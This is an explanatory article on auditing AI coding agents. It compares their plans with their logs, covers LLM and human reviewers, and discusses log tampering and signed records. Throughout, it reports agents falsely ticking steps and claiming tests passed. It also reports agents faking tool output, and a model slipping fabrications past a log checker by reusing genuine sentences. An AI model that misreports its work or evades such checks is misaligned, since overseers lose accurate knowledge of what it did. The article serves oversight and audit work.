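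Strict checks of this kind can even increase the share of surviving records that are false. Imagine 100 runs, each with a plan whose steps the agent ticks off. In 60 runs the agent completes every step, in 30 it skips a step and leaves the box empty, and in 10 it skips a step but ticks the box anyway. A team then adds an automatic check that rejects any plan with an empty box. The check passes 70 plans, 10 of which are false, so the share of false plans rises from 10% to 14%. If the team reruns the rejected jobs until they pass, and the agent behaves the same way each time, the share stays at 14%. The agent is no more likely to tick a box falsely than before, but the check has removed all 30 plans that openly showed a gap, and an auditor would have learned most from those.

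Meyer and Rowan's contrast between cars and school leavers also fits agents quite well. Users can easily test whether a feature works, so they will soon notice if the agent didn't build it. But a final check against the requirements usually leaves no trace in the product. One would therefore expect agents to skip mostly steps that leave no trace, as they did in Felder and colleagues' small sample, though perhaps not for the same reason as organisations. Agents' training probably depends heavily on results that a program can score, and these steps seldom affect the score.

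Organisations take some of their staff's work on good faith, because inspecting a surgeon's every move would be insulting as well as expensive, and colleagues overlook small lapses to save each other embarrassment. A team can examine everything an agent does without offending anyone. But trusting people also has a benefit, because committed staff tend to fix their mistakes quietly. A nurse who ticks a box too early may remember the omission an hour later and go back. An agent that ticks "risk file updated" without updating the file will not go back to fix it after the session ends, and the next session will start from a file that lists the step as done.

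Better logs do little about the gap between means and ends. Suppose the pump agent follows its plan. It writes a test that fails, corrects the delay, runs all the tests and updates the risk file, and the log records each step. But the test simulates a blockage by raising the pressure in the tube instantly. In a real tube the pressure takes several seconds to build up, so the alarm still sounds too late. Comparing the plan with the log would reveal no discrepancy. Finding the fault would take someone who knows how infusion pumps behave and who reads the test itself.

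## How can a plan be checked against what was done?

Comparing a plan with a log will expose many skipped and misplaced steps, but it won't reveal a badly designed test. A reviewer can make the comparison by hand for a single run, and a team can automate much of it for thousands of runs.

### The procedure, applied to the pump

The check has six steps:

1. *Freeze the plan.* Save the version that stood before the agent changed any code, with the time from the computer's clock.
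2. *Split it into checkable steps.* For each one, write down what the log should contain if the agent carried it out.
3. *Match each step to logged actions.* Note which steps are missing, partial or out of order.
4. *List the unplanned actions.*
5. *Tie each claim in the report to the action that would have verified it.*
6. *Repeat the important checks independently.*

Splitting the plan into checkable actions takes the most thought. The single step "Write a test that fails" requires three things in the log: a new test, a run of that test before the edit, and output in which it fails. The reviewer should decide what is required before opening the log, because a reviewer who has already seen the agent write a test at some point will be tempted to accept that as enough.

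| Planned step | What the log should contain | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the alarm module | A read of that file before the edit | Action 1 | Done |
| Write a test that fails | A new test and a failed run of it, both before the edit | A new test at action 4, after the edit | Not done as planned |
| Edit the delay | A change to the line that sets the delay, after the failed test | The change, at action 2 | Done too early |
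| Run all tests | A run of every test after the edit, with its output | A run of one test, at action 5 | Partly done |
| Update the risk file | A change to the risk file | Nothing | Not done |

The only unplanned action is reading a test file, which is harmless. Version control helps with this part of the check because it can list every changed line, including lines in files that don't appear in any logged command. If the agent had also lowered the alarm's volume, the reviewer would find that change at this step.

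Of the report's four claims, only "fixed the delay" is supported by an action, and the reviewer still has to read the output of the one test to see whether the fix worked. There is no failed run on the old code to support "reproduced the bug", no run of all the tests to support "all tests pass", and no change to the risk file to support "risk file updated".

For the last step, the reviewer runs the agent's new test on the old code, runs every test on the new code and opens the risk file. If the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, the reviewer has the evidence that the agent should have collected. The claim "reproduced the bug" is still false, because the agent never reproduced it. If the test passes on both versions, it doesn't detect the bug, and the pass in the agent's log is very weak evidence that the bug is fixed.

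Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, draw a similar rule for AI-assisted research from studies of software teams: whoever accepts a piece of work should be independent of its production. They allow a person, another agent or an automated process to fill that role. A second agent is good enough for rerunning the pump's tests, since the test software determines the result. It is less suited to deciding whether those are the right tests, especially if it runs on the same model as the first.

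### Why auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have the same problem of judging work they didn't see, often from records that the company itself produced. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* lists four ways to test whether a company's control works, where a control is a safeguard such as a second signature on large payments. They run from the one that ordinarily gives the least evidence to the one that gives the most:

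- *Inquiry*: asking people about the control.
- *Observation*: watching people carry it out.
- *Inspection*: examining the records that it leaves.
- *Reperformance*: carrying it out again independently.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* explains much of this order. Inquiry alone isn't enough to conclude that a control works. Observation is better, but it covers only the time when the auditor is present, and people may act differently when watched. Records can cover the whole year, but their reliability depends on where they came from. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, the auditor obtained it directly, or it is an original document. Reperformance does well on these criteria because the auditor produces the result.

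In auditing terms, an agent's report counts as inquiry, because it is the agent's answer when asked what it did. Asking the agent to confirm the report only adds more evidence of the same kind, and the PCAOB warns that more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality.

Examining the log is inspection, watching the session live would be observation, and rerunning the tests is reperformance. Reading the plan is also inspection, but of a document about intentions. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* distinguishes between whether a control would work if people followed it and whether it actually operates. The pump plan is evidence that the approach would have worked if followed, since its five steps were a sensible way to fix the delay, but it is almost no evidence of whether the agent followed them.

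The ranking has exceptions, which is why the standards include the word "ordinarily". If the reviewer runs the pump's tests and they all pass, that is strong evidence about the code. It doesn't show that the agent ran them, and the log is better evidence of whether it did than the rerun is.

The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. In the pump example, if the log shows no change to the risk file, that is enough to reject "risk file updated". If the log did show a change, the reviewer would still have to read the file to see whether the agent had written anything useful. Both conclusions assume that the log is complete and unaltered, which auditors have to test for any record a company gives them.

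### Conformance checking

Businesses already compare plans with logs at scale. Process mining is a family of methods for analysing the event logs that office software keeps, such as the time-stamped steps in handling an order. One branch, conformance checking, compares those logs with a model of how the process should run. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe its leading technique, called alignment. The software looks for the path through the model that comes closest to what happened, and pairs the two using three kinds of move:

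- A *synchronous move* pairs a logged action with the same step in the model.
- A *log move* marks an action that the model doesn't allow at that point.
- A *model move* marks a required step that the log doesn't contain at that point.

The standard costs are 0 for a synchronous move and 1 for either kind of mismatch, according to *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021). The best alignment is the one with the lowest total cost. For the pump, with the plan as the model, it looks like this:

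| Log | Plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alarm module | Read the alarm module | 0 |
| – | Write a test that fails | 1 |
| Edit the delay | Edit the delay | 0 |
| Read a test file | – | 1 |
| Write a new test | – | 1 |
| Run that test | – | 1 |
| – | Run all tests | 1 |
| – | Update the risk file | 1 |

The total is 6. To turn this into a score, called fitness, the software compares it with the worst case, in which nothing matches:

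Fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst case)

With five logged actions and five planned steps, the worst-case cost is 10, so the pump's fitness is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. When the plan is a single ordered list, the cost equals |P| + |L| − 2 × LCS(P, L), in the notation that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use for divergence. The main difference from divergence is that this cost also counts unplanned actions.

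The score still depends on what counts as a match. If the reviewer accepts the single test run as "run all tests", the cost falls to 4 and fitness rises to 0.6. If the reviewer accepts the late test as the planned one, the software can pair the two tests instead of the two edits, also for a cost of 6. Pairing the edits implies that the agent tested too late, while pairing the tests implies that it edited too early, and the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

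Equal costs are also poorly suited to safety work. A run that completed the first four steps and skipped only the risk file would have a fitness of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes cost functions that heavily penalise skipping steps treated as milestones. If skipping the risk file costs 10, the same run has a fitness of 1 − 10/18, or 0.44.

Unlike a list, a process model can allow two steps in either order or require one of two alternatives. That would accommodate Oota and colleagues' household plan, which gives two places to look for a tomato. Rehse and colleagues say few organisations use conformance checking partly because someone has to build such a model, and also because the method requires heavy computation and focuses narrowly on the order of activities. With agents, the plan serves as a first draft of the model, but a person or a language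 model still has to turn its prose into steps that software can match to the agent's actions.

### Rules for agents' logs

Recent work on agents more often checks rules than computes alignments. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules in a formal language that can express order, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Each rule has a weight, and the score is

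Compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules).

Suppose the pump's reviewer writes four rules. The agent must read the alarm module before the edit (weight 1), see a test fail before the edit (weight 2), run all tests after the edit (weight 2) and change the risk file (weight 5). The agent breaks the last three, so it scores 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. With equal weights it would score 0.25. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the weights strongly affect the score, so a reader needs to see the weights and preferably the list of broken rules.

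A harness can also check some of the rules while the agent works. It can block an edit if no test has failed yet, but it can't detect a broken risk-file rule until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez tried this with seven models on artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls. Without enforcement, every model was worst at keeping the overall order of calls. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning, but letting the model insist, improved compliance for five of the seven. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule worked worst for four models, because the agent had no chance to recover.

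They also trained a small model with the compliance score as part of its reward. On types of task it hadn't trained on, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. These gains are encouraging for developers, but an auditor should be cautious about using the same score afterwards, since the model may have learned to satisfy the rules as written without doing what they were meant to ensure.

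Rules can forbid actions as well as require them, and the right rules can depend on the situation. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests how well agents follow written procedures, includes an example where the monitor a user wants is already in stock, so any run that creates a purchase order fails. For the pump, a rule against changing any other alarm setting would catch the lowered volume, even though the plan doesn't mention volume.

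*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) treats agents' runs as event logs and merges them into one graph of the workflow, with a node for each recurring action. A team could build such a graph from a few hundred coding runs and compare it with the agents' plans to see which planned steps they regularly leave out.

### How reliable are automated judges?

Rules work best when each step of the plan has a clear entry in the log. Many plans are too vague for that, so teams often give the plan and log to a language-model judge. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, argue against using one judge to assess everything. Their goal-plan-action framework uses separate judges for criteria such as plan quality, adherence to the plan and tool use.

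The judges were tested on 59 runs by research agents, in which human experts had marked 281 errors. Together, the specialised judges found 267 of these (95%), while a single general judge found at most 154 (55%). The judge for plan adherence also scored each run, and its score matched a human annotator's on a three-level scale for 86% of the runs.

The judge's record on individual errors is more mixed. It found 89% of the errors that people had classed as failures to follow the plan, but only 52% of the errors it flagged belonged to that class. Jia and colleagues attribute the 52% partly to incomplete human labels. However, the published accuracy figures are consistent with counting only the 281 marked errors. If so, the judge's "false alarms" were mostly real errors of another kind, and the figures don't measure how often it would flag sound work.

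Jia and colleagues didn't run this judge on their 31 coding runs, because the coding agent's records contained no explicit plan. The good result for plan adherence therefore comes entirely from web research agents.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *ContractEval*. They took 200 clean records of agents following written procedures and made six faulty versions of each, with one known fault per version. The faults included a missing step, two steps in the wrong order, an extra action and a wrong choice between alternatives. Four models then judged all 1,400 records.

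Judges that saw only the final answer missed 58% of the faults on average. Those that also saw the log missed 49%. The best of them, GPT-5.4, never flagged a clean record but still missed 29%. It did no better when the researchers gave it a structured list of the steps the agent should have taken. Even with the list, it passed 157 of the 200 records with a missing step and 185 of the 200 with steps in the wrong order. Those two faults, which are also what went wrong with the pump, account for nearly all of its misses.

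GPT-5.4 did far better when it only extracted a list of what the agent had done, and ordinary code compared that list with the expected steps. This method correctly sorted 98% of the records into clean and faulty, and named the right kind of fault in 90%. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because people had checked the expected steps beforehand and each record had at most one fault. Even so, the result is a good reason to let a model read the log and leave the matching to code. Newer models may be better judges than GPT-5.4, but a team should test that before relying on it.

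### Testing a judge with planted errors

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich discovered that their judge was too lenient only by coding 99 claims by hand. A team can check a judge with less work by planting errors in copies of its records. It can copy the records of a run in which the agent ran every test, delete the test entry from the copied log, and leave "all tests pass" in the report. It can also reverse the order of the test and the edit, or remove the change to the risk file. The team knows the right answers because it made the errors. It should mix in unaltered records to count false alarms, and keep all the copies separate from the real files.

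The results also help to correct the judge's figures. Let s be the share of planted false claims that the judge flags, f the share of true claims that it flags, and q the share of claims it flags in real work. The true share of false claims is then roughly

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

If a judge flags 71% of planted errors, 5% of true claims and 18% of the claims in real reports, then the estimated share of false claims in those reports is (0.18 − 0.05) ÷ (0.71 − 0.05), or about 20%. This correction works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, because a judge may miss most omitted steps but catch nearly every other kind of error. A team should therefore report the share of planted errors caught separately for each kind of error. Singh and colleagues point out that real failures can also be ambiguous, overlap, or get repaired later in the run, so a judge that does well on planted errors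 may still do worse in practice.

### How reliable are people?

Human reviewers have trouble with agents' records too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes to an aquarium with daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed.

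The second study compared three ways of summarising a run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants caught it 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A tidy agent-written plan could easily lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer for the same reason.

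For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48), too small a difference to mean much. Confidence rose more, and it rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The new design helped people find errors faster. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the designs. A busy reviewer would often skip this kind of reperformance.

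*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Eight participants answered 93% of questions about agents' runs correctly with its interface, compared with 80% using an existing dashboard. But these questions told participants what to look for, such as which terminal commands the agent had run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the result was correct, so participants had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a reviewer will do better with "did this test fail before the edit?" than with "did the agent follow its plan?" The second step of the procedure produces specific questions like the first.

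### Which runs to check

Developers rarely read whole logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. Spot checks can work well if developers don't just check the runs they happen to notice.

The PCAOB describes three ways to choose what to test: examine everything, pick specific items, or take a sample. Examining everything makes sense if software can do it effectively, so a team can match every plan to its log automatically. People can then check the runs where a mistake would do the most harm, since the PCAOB requires more persuasive evidence as the risk rises. For the pump, these would include any run that touched the alarm or dosing code, and any in which the agent skipped a safety step. Irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders, are another good reason for a person to check a run. They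 were only 0.3% of the actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, so a person could probably look at all of them.

Suppose the pump's makers have 1,000 agent runs in a month, and 40 of them touched the alarm. A reviewer checks all 40 in detail, along with 60 of the other 960 chosen at random. If 5% of those 960 contain a false claim, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance drops to about 45%, so finding none wouldn't rule out a rare problem.

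The random sample is necessary because the high-risk runs aren't typical. If eight of the 40 alarm runs have a false claim, the team can't conclude that a fifth of all runs do. The PCAOB likewise doesn't allow auditors to extend results from hand-picked items to the whole population. If three of the 60 random runs have a false claim, the team can estimate a rate of 5% for the other 960, though anything from about 1% to 14% would be plausible.

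The PCAOB also tells auditors to make their choice of tests somewhat unpredictable. The people who write an agent's instructions will remember last month's audit, even if the agent does not. If they know that reviewers check only for a test run and a change to the risk file, they may tune the agent to produce those two entries and neglect the rest.

### Which meaning of "faithful" each check covers

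| Meaning | Check |
|---|---|
| Adherence | Match the frozen plan's steps to the log, by hand, by alignment or with rules |
| Completeness | List the unplanned actions and changed lines, and look for them in the plan and report |
| Contemporaneous | Compare the time on the frozen plan with the time of the first edit |
| Reliance | Rerun the task with an altered plan |
| Stated reasons | None |

None of these checks shows whether the agent's stated reasons were its actual reasons. Rerunning the pump agent with a different number in the old code comment would test one stated reason, but only a reviewer who already suspected the comment would think to do so. A reviewer can still always check whether a stated reason is a good one. If the plan cites the product requirements and they do call for the new delay, the value is right even if the agent took it from the comment.

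## Can the log itself be trusted?

Matching a plan to a log shows what the agent did only if the log is accurate, and a harness can leave things out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents this in SWE-agent, which accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected them, prompted it for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, such rejections left tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs, and each log still looked complete.

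The harness never ran the refused calls, so these logs could still be accurate about what the agent did, but they would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs were misleading, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Other gaps in a log

An accurate log may cover only part of the work. Suppose one session reads the pump's alarm module and a second session edits the delay. A reviewer who has only the second log would think the agent had changed the code without reading it.

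The model's reasoning may also be missing from the log. Some providers return only a summary of it, so the harness can't save the full version. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposed format for agents' logs, includes reasoning only "where available".

Logs can disappear too, and a missing log looks the same whether someone hid it or a disk failed. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, advises auditors to report the loss as a fault in record-keeping and leave the original question undecided.

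An agent may be able to edit its own log. Claude Code, for example, keeps its session file as plain text, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to change it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviewed a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, agents had faked tool output in more than 7% of the transcripts, but the reviewers saw no successful edits to the original transcripts.

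### How to make changes visible

A digest, or content hash, changes whenever the text it covers does. In a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the one before it. If H is the function that calculates digests and ‖ joins texts together, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ entryᵢ).

The pump's log has five entries. If someone rewrites entry 2, h₂ changes, and so do h₃, h₄ and h₅. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the latest digest needs a copy elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a chain of this kind, suggests outside storage that accepts only additions.

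In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), researchers tested a chain whose digests also depend on a secret key. They altered ten-entry logs in five ways, such as changing, removing or swapping entries, and the check caught all 500 alterations. The simulated attacker didn't have the key. None of the trials cut entries off the end of a log. A chain alone can't reveal that kind of removal because the shorter chain is still valid. If the pump agent's log ended with a failed test, someone could remove that entry without breaking the chain.

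The record also needs a signature, which ties the digest to whoever holds a private key, and a timestamp from an outside service, which shows that the digest existed by a certain time. The signed statement must name the commit, or a reader won't know which code the log belongs to.

### One signed record, field by field

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) combine a signature, log digests and a commit in one statement. They describe a design but don't report using it. In their invented example, a developer and an agent limit how fast an online service accepts orders. Kainan and Hershman both work for JFrog, a software company whose product stores the logs in that example.

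| Field | Example | What it gives a reader |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Commit bf02510, with its address and digest | The exact code change that the statement covers |
| `processType` | Code development | The kind of work |
| `providers` | Cursor 3.5.33, cursor-agent 1.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | The harness, the agent, and the model requested and used |
| `traceId` | A name based on the feature | A label that groups the sessions |
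| `sessionsLogs` | Addresses and digests of three logs | A way to fetch each log and check that it hasn't changed |
| `tools` | Read, Write, and a tool that lists the service's addresses | A way to find affected work if a tool later proves unsafe |
| `contextArtifacts` | Development and architecture guidelines, with digests | The exact guidelines that the sessions received |
| `custom` | Starting commit and task FIN-3678 | The code before the work, and the request behind it |
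| `result`, `intents`, `processSummary` | "COMPLETED", with short prose accounts | Claims about the work, which still need checking |
| `owner`, `reviewers` | ada@myorg.com in both | The people who answer for the change and oversee it |
| `startTimestamp`, `endTimestamp` | 08:51:02 and 09:10:44 | How long the work took |
| `createdAt`, `createdBy` | 09:11:02, by the recording tool | When the tool produced the statement |

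Two other fields identify the format. The list of sessions is probably the most useful part for an auditor. The first session covered about one minute of a process that took nearly 20 minutes, so someone who read only that session's log would miss most of the work. The owner and the reviewer are the same person, so the statement gives no evidence of independent review.

After the agent wrote the new code file, the first log also recorded the file's digest as the SHA-256 value for an empty file, yet the agent replied that it had added the limit. The value is surely a placeholder, but in a real log it would suggest that the agent had saved nothing, and the signature would still be valid.

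In the full design, a separate program checks the signature, the commit and the log digests, and blocks the change if any of them is missing or wrong. Because GitHub treats a skipped check as passed, a program running there has to report a failure when it finds no evidence.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the content and that it hasn't changed since. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show whether the content is complete or true.

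Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the log kept by a harness called aider. They then made aider leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A hash chain detects changes to a finished log, which explains the 500 detected alterations, but these 28 logs were already false when aider wrote them.

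Zhao proves a related limit. Suppose a hospital's investigator wants to confirm that nobody ever ran the pump with a four-second delay. The log would be identical whether nobody did this or the agent did it through a route that the harness didn't record, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases. "Confirmed" would be wrong in the second case, so the rule can never safely give that answer, however secure the log's signature is.

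A single genuine entry showing a four-second run would refute the claim, but confirming it requires a separate record, such as the test unit's own list of the software it had run. The proof holds only if this second record is accurate and the team under audit can't change it.

The same problem affects approvals. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of one for that email. A plan approval that only the harness records is similarly weak evidence. Storing each approval on a separate server with the plan's digest would tie the approval to the plan's exact text.

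### Putting the recorder out of reach

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no such record, and three kept only a log written by their own software. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16. People checked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample didn't include this property.

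Careful reading doesn't make up for the lack of a second record to check the log against. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, the model that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers working in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

The researchers then built a recorder outside the harness. One part copies every message between the harness and the model, and another logs the processes that start and the files that change. A program compares the resulting record, which they call a ledger, with the harness's log to find anything the log omits, invents or rewrites. Text that a harness legitimately writes itself doesn't count as an invention or a rewrite.

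The researchers fixed the program's rules before the runs, and it caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. In the 84 unaltered logs, it flagged only real omissions by SWE-agent. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to one after the researchers added exemptions, which they had written partly after reading those logs.

The recorder needs to capture both the messages and the processes. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The copied messages showed the false pass, but the process record revealed the failure in all 11 runs because it included the test program's failure exit code.

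A model that knew the rules got all 35 of its fabrications past the program by reusing genuine sentences from the same log. For the pump, that could mean copying a true "all tests pass" from early in the run to the end, after a later test had failed. A small fix, counting each recorded sentence only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

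These results are good evidence for an outside recorder, though the tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The design also assumes that whoever runs the recorder is honest. The model provider's copies can help check that assumption. In the GPT-5.5 runs, all 708 copies matched the ledger exactly.

### Showing that the plan came first

A digest can also date a plan without revealing its text:

1. Calculate the frozen plan's digest before the first edit.
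2. Send the digest to an outside timestamping service, which returns it with the time and a signature.
3. Make the digest the first entry in the log's hash chain.
4. At the audit, recalculate the digest from the saved plan and compare.

If the digests match, that exact text existed by the time on the timestamp. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes this use of timestamps and notes that readers must still trust the organisation if the same organisation runs the log. The third step adds evidence about order. All later digests in the chain depend on the plan's digest, so nobody could have calculated them before the plan was final.

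A team could still cheat by doing the work in an unrecorded session, writing a plan to match, registering it and then repeating the work. It could also register several plans and show the auditor only the one that fits best, which is a reason to keep a list of all registered plans. Even a plan with a reliable date may not have influenced the agent.

Dai and colleagues used the method on their own research by committing their checking rules, with digests, before the GPT-5.5 runs began. Readers can therefore verify that the researchers didn't adjust the rules to fit those logs.

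Kainan and Hershman's statement has no field for a plan. A team could list a plan among the context artifacts, but the recording tool creates the statement after the commit (18 seconds later in the example). The statement's signature therefore can't show that the plan came before the work. The plan needs its own earlier timestamp to show that.

### What related proposals connect

Several older formats record where software comes from. in-toto and SLSA produce signed records of how people and machines build software, while SPDX and CycloneDX list its components. TRACE, a draft format, records how AI agents run. Kainan and Hershman point out that none of these formats links an agent's sessions to the commit they affected. Newer proposals, including Birkholz and colleagues' format and Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), come closer to doing so.

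| Proposal | What it connects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | A named step and the files it produced | Which sessions affected a commit |
| SLSA | A software package and the build that made it | How anyone wrote the source code |
| SPDX, CycloneDX | A package and its components | The process behind them |
| TRACE 0.2 | A run and its model, policy and tool-call digest | The resulting commit |
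| Agent Trace 0.1.0 | Lines of code and a conversation and model | Signing and storage |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | A signed session and, optionally, a commit and changed lines | Actions that the recorder missed |
| Agentic process evidence | A commit and the digests of its session logs | Sessions that the recorder missed |

Agent Trace helps people find the conversation behind a line of code, but it offers weak protection against tampering. Its example digest uses murmur3, a fast hash function that isn't designed to resist deliberate forgery. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes signed records of agents' important actions. That proposal and the one by Birkholz and colleagues are both internet drafts that have expired.

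Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish links that the software records as it runs, links that a person or model infers later, and links that the agent declares. For the pump, the logged test run is recorded, a judge's verdict that it matches the plan is inferred, and the agent's tick is declared. A signature can protect all three, but it doesn't make the tick more reliable. The descriptions of agent-logging systems they reviewed didn't mention signing or other protection against tampering, though their selection of 71 works was not exhaustive.

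### Use so far, and what the law requires

Git AI and agentdiff are already available. Cunniffe's *Shipping Message-level Attribution* describes Git AI, which saves full sessions and links them to lines of code. The other tool, agentdiff, signs a record of each commit's AI-written lines. Both descriptions come from the tools' makers, and neither includes measurements of how complete the records are.

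The closest measured case is the use of signed build records, which are simpler than session logs. Azarang examined 15 public projects that had adopted tools for producing these records. An outsider could confirm that published signed records matched the released files in only five of them. Seven others had released only source code on the site where they declared the records, so there were no built files there to check, though their records may exist elsewhere.

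The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Kainan and Hershman note that the duties cover a high-risk system in operation and don't automatically extend to a tool used to develop another product. They might therefore not cover an agent that writes ordinary software for a pump. Zhao adds that two standards for AI logging were still unfinished in September 2026.

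Other logging rules apply in particular industries. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the payment-card industry's security standard requires companies to keep tamper-proof audit trails for 12 months, with three months immediately accessible. Under the industry's guidance on AI, companies should also, where possible, log enough to audit the prompts and reasoning behind an output. US federal cloud services must keep logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage. These rules cover particular systems' security and don't require a signed link between an agent's session and a commit. The FDA's audit-trail rule matters more for the pump if the manufacturer uses the log as one of its required records.

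### Storage, privacy and length

The second record, a ledger, is practical to store for short sessions. In the GPT-5.5 runs, it needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. The researchers' version took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each copy.

Privacy is harder because prompts and tool results can contain personal data. A pump maker's logs, for example, might include details from a patient's complaint. Privacy law may require the company to delete data that an auditor wants to keep. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and builds the chain from digests, so the operator can later erase the content and still verify the chain. A reviewer could then confirm that the system had allowed a test command to run, but might no longer be able to read its output. Zhao suggests collecting only the fields that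 a check needs, which is easier if the team decides what to check before the work starts.

More data doesn't necessarily help a human or model reader. When Dai and colleagues gave model readers the ledger as well as the log, the readers' success rate at identifying the fault the agent had worked on changed by at most two percentage points in the first set of runs. In the GPT-5.5 runs, one reader's success rate fell by six points. The program did better because it compared the two records item by item, so people had only the differences to read.
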